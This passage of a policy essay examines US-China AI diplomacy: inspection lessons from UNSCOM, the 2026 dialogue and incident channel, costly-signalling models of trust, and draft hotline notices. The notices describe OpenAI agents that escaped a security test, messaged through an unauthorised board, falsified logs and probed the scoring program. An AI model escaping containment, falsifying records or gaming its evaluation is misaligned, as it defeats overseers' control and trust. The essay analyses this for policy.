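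Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* stresses that this second operation took place without UNSCOM's knowledge and collected information outside its mandate. Arms Control Association had already said that the earlier reports might have "fatally undermined" the commission's credibility. UNSCOM also failed because Iraq had obstructed it for years and refused to let inspectors back after the United States and Britain bombed the country in December 1998. But the reports of spying made it much harder to argue that Iraq should readmit the inspectors, and inspections didn't restart until late 2002.

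Any monitoring device in a data center would raise the same suspicion. The network device described earlier gives the developer a copy of everything it sends to inspectors through the cable, but that wouldn't reveal a hidden radio transmitter. The relay stations in Iraq are supposed to have sent out what they picked up by radio, and if Gellman's sources were right, Iraq's technicians handled the relays and still missed the antennas. A host would want to choose at random from a set of identical devices, take some apart and keep the rest in a shielded room.

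AI inspections would be more tempting to abuse in one respect. The Americans in Iraq needed hidden equipment to listen to the army's conversations because those had nothing to do with the inspectors' job. An auditor with permission to read training code would not need hidden equipment, and his government could copy a method from the code without breaking any inspection rule.

UNSCOM relied on experts lent and paid by their own governments. The Security Council addressed this weakness in December 1999 by replacing UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose staff worked for the UN. An AI inspectorate could adopt the same rule, but most people who understand frontier training well enough to do this work are employed by the American and Chinese companies it would have to inspect.

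## What do Washington and Beijing tell each other now, and what could build trust?

Any AI inspectorate is a long way off. By late November 2026, Washington and Beijing had agreed to talk about AI risks and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents, but had not published any rules for using it.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official talks on AI between Washington and Beijing, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), citing four attendees, the Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time, thinks Beijing sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy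 and Schonander (2026) also blame the choice of delegates. Washington sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, according to the White House statement that Pravda's *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia* quotes in Slovak. The wording would allow an AI system to identify an incoming missile and recommend a response, as long as a person made the decision. It is therefore narrower than the agreement the Los Angeles Times describes, which would keep AI out of nuclear command and control. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country's policy depended on the other's, so the two governments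 only had to negotiate when and where to announce their position.

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but the administration showed little interest until April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities. At a summit in Beijing in May, Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the dialogue would cover ways to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors".

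The first session took place in the United States in September, during a round of trade talks. Bessent chaired it with He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. A few days later Trump and Xi met in Washington, and each government published its own account of the results, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both include plans for a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents, but the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, while the Chinese text calls it AI. The White House also says both sides agreed to use Trump's term, but a Chinese spokesperson quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline* says only that Beijing respects the American wording. The two accounts also differ on whether the next exchange was due "by November" or "in November".

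These differences are small, but both texts leave a larger gap. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

Bessent went a little further in a speech on 10 November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. But EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that he gave no start date for the channel and didn't explain how warnings would work.

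Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the official Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had also agreed a human must be involved before either country launches a major military operation. Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 statement, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government included it in a written statement after the meeting.

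United Daily News reported that the dialogue's next session would take place on 27 November, but it is unclear whether it did. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

| Subject | In an official text | Only in Bessent's remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Humans keep control over the decision to use them | |
| Other military uses | Both countries should develop military AI prudently | No major operation without a human involved |
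| Dialogue | The two sides will discuss risks and benefits | They expect to exchange methods of testing models before release |
| Incidents | The two sides will set up a channel | Each side will warn the other promptly about serious incidents |

Neither government has promised in writing to disclose any particular fact by any particular time.

### Chip controls and missing counterparts

The dispute over chips continued throughout these talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centers. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need a license to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. China's Commerce Ministry threatened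 countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead.

American experts who support the dialogue mostly want to keep it separate from export controls, but the same officials deal with both. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new chip rule, so Bessent's department was drafting it while he was preparing for talks on AI safety. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry describes the first AI session as part of the two countries' trade consultations. He Lifeng can therefore easily bring up chips whenever Bessent brings up safety.

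Washington could bargain with chips, since a valuable concession can make a country more willing to accept inspections. But Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can buy with a licence, so Beijing might not give up much for more of them. It would probably value Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips more. Trump has suggested allowing their sale in two or three years, when they will no longer be the most advanced.

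Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, opposes any such bargain. He argues that safety is too complicated for a country to do well as a half-hearted concession, and that the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials only want better access to chips. This is a good argument about research, which depends on people who want to solve the problem, but it is weaker for a cap on compute, because inspectors can count chips whatever the government's reasons for declaring them.

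The two countries also lack matching offices to run the channel. The Treasury leads for the United States, but CAISI, which tests AI models, belongs to the Commerce Department. In China, He Lifeng leads the talks, the Commerce Ministry reports on them, the Foreign Ministry published the summit results, and other regulators register and test models. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, one of the most senior Communist Party leaders. That would give the talks authority, but they think both sides also need to include technical experts.

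EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) says neither government has announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. A message sent to the Treasury at night might not reach anyone who can tell a runaway AI agent from an ordinary hack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, distinguishes research accidents from deliberate attacks and says that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, thinks the channel needs dedicated technical staff. He adds that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents.

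### What the dialogue is for

Sheehan, who works at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". He thinks binding agreements are probably impossible for now. Each government would reduce risks for its own reasons and use the talks to help the other do the same. He would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, but the example shows that he would accept making a rival's models somewhat more capable if the safety gain were much larger. He also thinks the US could learn from China's experience of regulating AI, including its system for registering and testing models.

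The talks could show whether Chinese officials understand a danger, because people who have worked seriously on a problem can usually discuss it in detail. Sheehan doesn't expect them to show whether those officials are honest. Without that contact, each side will tend to assume that the other is ignoring safety. Sheehan admits that understanding a risk doesn't guarantee acting on it. A government might know exactly how an AI agent could escape and still decide that testing for it would take too long.

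MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, adopt Sheehan's idea of parallel action but want a narrower agenda. The talks would first cover cyberattacks, AI help with making weapons, and unreliable AI that could damage critical infrastructure. Experts from both governments would meet regularly to compare ways of testing for and reducing these risks. The talks would leave out chip controls, Chinese access to American models and any attempt to make China stop releasing model weights. Red lines could come later, once some trust had returned. MacCarthy and Schonander disagree with Chris McGuire, a former US official who wants the dialogue to aim for agreements that limit development in both countries, with stronger limits on China. After the September summit, McGuire told a panel that its modest results might be close to the most the relationship allows.

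The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, hoped for more. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which came out before the September talks, proposes five results:

1. a channel for urgent safety warnings
2. a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would require slower development
3. a working group on slowing development, with a date for its next meeting
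4. a commitment to publish the latest research on aligning and controlling AI
5. a joint presidential statement on the danger of losing control of AI

The September texts include only the first, and only as a plan. The date for another exchange meets part of the third, but neither government said the exchange would be about slowing down. Before the talks, Bessent had said that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

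The fourth proposal involves the most ambitious disclosure on the list. The Center for American Progress argues that better alignment and control aren't a lasting competitive advantage, and that some safety practices might be worth publishing even if China published nothing. This argument is harder to accept for a full training recipe, because the recipe would also make a rival's AI agents more useful. The Center also supports strict protection of other American technology, so someone would have to decide which research counts as alignment research.

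Chinese commentators have been more specific about incident reports. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, calls for the two sides to agree on how to classify risks and grade their severity. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what to include and what to do if a side fails to report. American officials' public remarks don't cover the last point. The post also proposes giving more countries a say. It quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggests that his state could try out cooperation first if the federal government is slow.

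An earlier CCTV post set out two principles for the talks. The two sides should distinguish real security threats from technological competition, and Washington should show that its rules bind American companies before it asks China to accept them. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has largely met the second principle, since it has forced Anthropic to take models off the market and made OpenAI limit a release. But the order against Anthropic restricted foreign access to its models, so Beijing could see it as another export control.

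In Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, Gilad Abiri argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's remarks about testing before release suggest that Washington might be willing to do so. The governments could compare their procedures without promising to use the same ones, which would fit Sheehan's approach. A treaty is much less likely. Kyle Chan, another Brookings researcher, says in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (The Straits Times) that a grand bargain on AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

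### How rivals can learn to trust each other

Washington and Beijing could reach a deadlock if each waits for the other to prove its good faith first. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to break this kind of deadlock. A state announces a small concession that it can safely make and its rival can verify, then carries it out on schedule, even if the rival hasn't promised anything in return. If the rival responds with a concession of its own, the first state takes a slightly larger step. If the rival takes advantage, the first state responds in proportion and goes back to smaller steps.

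Washington could use this method with incident notices. It might promise that the next time an American company's AI agents make a serious escape, it will report the incident within three days, whether or not Beijing makes the same promise. If Beijing then reported an incident of its own, Washington could include more technical detail in later notices.

However, a hostile state can make friendly gestures too. Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), argues that a gesture reassures a rival if it requires a sacrifice large enough to deter a state planning to cheat but small enough for a sincere state to accept.

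The earlier example of inspections in China gives some invented numbers to work with. An agreement was worth 10 to China if it complied and 30 if it ran a covert project that inspectors missed. Suppose Washington will sign only if it believes Beijing is sincere, and a Beijing that plans to cheat is confident of getting away with it. China could send one of three signals:

| Signal | Cost if sincere | Cost if planning to cheat | Result if sincere | Result if planning to cheat |
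|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to comply | 0 | 0 | +10 | +30 |
| Pay for a joint research centre | 8 | 8 | +2 | +22 |
| Open a large data center to permanent inspection | 6 | 34 | +4 | −4 |

Sincere and cheating governments would both be willing to make the promise or pay for the research centre, so Washington learns nothing from either signal. Making the centre more expensive wouldn't help, because a sincere government would pay at most 10, while a cheating one would pay up to 30. Only a sincere government would open the data centre. It would lose 6 because inspectors might learn its secrets, but a cheating government would also lose the site it needs for its covert project.

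The signal works only if the cheat needs that site. If it has plenty of chips hidden elsewhere, it might lose only 16 instead of 34 by opening the data center. It would still gain a net 14 from the agreement, so it would open the site too. As the number of chips in the world grows, a government would have to open more sites to send a convincing signal.

Real signals also leave some doubt. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 40% chance that Beijing is sincere. If 90% of sincere governments would open the data center and 15% of insincere ones would too, seeing it open should raise Washington's estimate to 80%:

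0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.15) = 0.8

By this reasoning, handing over a valuable training method would be a poor signal of sincerity. A sincere state and a cheat would lose about the same amount of their lead, and the rival would become stronger. Opening a data center to the rival is more informative because it takes away something a cheat would need. Governments that want to build trust should therefore start with sites and chips and leave training methods until later.

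### A notice about the Hugging Face breach

Notifying each other of incidents would reveal less than any other step available, and the two governments have already agreed to a channel for it. The attack on Hugging Face shows what such a notice could contain. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Even with a hotline, Washington couldn't have told Beijing whose agents were probably involved until a week after the attack ended.

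The breach might not have qualified for a notice. Triolo thinks a notice would likely be triggered if an AI agent got into websites in either country without permission, which would include Hugging Face. Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, and the breach might not meet that standard. But Chinese developers publish many of their models through Hugging Face, so Beijing would have had good reason to ask whether the agents had tampered with any files.

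If the channel had existed, Washington might have sent this notice the day after OpenAI's discovery:

> *First notice, 21 July 2026.* AI agents belonging to the American company OpenAI probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They had escaped from a security test. OpenAI discovered this on 20 July and is working to contain them. The US government did not order or approve the attack. We don't yet know whether the agents reached any systems in China. Chinese developers who use Hugging Face should check their files and accounts for changes since 11 July. A technical officer can answer questions through this channel at any time.

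A second notice could have followed in late August, when OpenAI and outside investigators published their findings:

> *Second notice, 27 August 2026.* About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI believed it had isolated them, but they exchanged messages through an unauthorised board. They also falsified logs, so affected organisations should check any records the agents could have changed against other evidence. The agents mainly seem to have been trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Developers running similar tests should confirm that their agents can't communicate with each other.

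These notices would let Chinese companies look for damage and check their own tests for the same weakness. Washington could still withhold several things:

- the software vulnerabilities the agents exploited, at least until the affected companies had fixed them
- the models' architecture, training methods and unpublished test scores
- the test tasks and scoring program
- flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system
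- full records of the agents' commands, which could show an attacker how to repeat the breach

A government's denial that it was involved in an attack might be the most important message for preventing a crisis, but it is also the hardest to believe, because a government that had ordered the attack would deny it too. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government could assure the other that a similar incident wasn't a deliberate attack.

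Washington could send hashes of OpenAI's network records with the first notice. If a dispute arose later, it could show some of the records to investigators, who could confirm that nobody had changed them since 21 July. The hashes wouldn't prove that the records were genuine before then. A history of prompt and accurate notices would probably build more trust, including notices about incidents that the other side would never have discovered.

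The Center for American Progress suggested starting the September talks with a technical briefing on the breach, where Chinese officials could ask questions. It quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who thinks the United States can influence China by showing honestly what it has seen and how it is responding. A briefing would reveal more than a notice, because good questions about how the agents escaped detection could expose the flaws in OpenAI's monitoring. It would be safer to hold the briefing after OpenAI had fixed them.

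### After incident notices

The next step would be to exchange test methods, as Bessent expects. Officials could begin with general procedures, such as when to test a model and how to record the results, and leave out hazardous questions and elicitation methods. Sheehan also suggests moving to broader approaches if a technical discussion becomes too risky. Each side would learn how seriously the other takes testing, but couldn't tell whether the other follows its own procedures.

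Washington and Beijing could hold joint exercises, starting with an invented incident in which they measure how long a warning takes to reach someone who understands it. This would give each government some practical evidence of how the other handles a crisis, without revealing how either country's companies build AI.

They could then test the same model separately and compare scores. A Chinese model with public weights would suit this well, because neither side would have to give the other access to a secret system. Suppose the American testers get the model to solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks and the Chinese testers get it to solve 45%. The Chinese testers would learn that they had underestimated the model and that better methods exist, but they wouldn't learn what those methods are from the score alone.

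A larger step would be staged reciprocal disclosure, in which each side reveals a little more after the other does. The two governments might declare their large data centers in ten batches. If one stopped after receiving the fourth batch, the other would have disclosed only one batch more than it had received. But each side could save its most sensitive sites for last, and the side going second could then receive the other's and withhold its own. Choosing at random which sites go into each batch would reduce this danger, although neither government could be sure that the other had drawn up its full list honestly.

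This approach suits chip counts better than training methods, because a government can reveal a tenth of its data centers but can't usefully reveal only part of a training method such as an optimiser. A good hint may also be enough for the rival to guess the rest of the method.

Exchanging evaluators would reveal the most. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The METR staff inside Anthropic and the Apollo Research team that will work inside OpenAI are examples of this, but they don't work for a rival government.

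Chinese companies could admit evaluators from their own country on similar terms. The two groups of evaluators could compare procedures and findings for a year or two before either government considered admitting the other's experts. Under Kydd's reasoning, admitting evaluators who are free to publish bad results would be a useful signal, because doing so is riskier for a company with something to hide. The signal is weaker if the company can redact whatever it likes.

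This start would also partly meet CCTV's demand that American companies face independent audits before Washington asks for Chinese concessions. The companies' pledges are voluntary, but an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. Admitting Chinese evaluators would be a much bigger step, and Trump has shown no interest in it. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he told reporters after the September summit that the United States was at least a year ahead and added, "I'm not looking to open it up."
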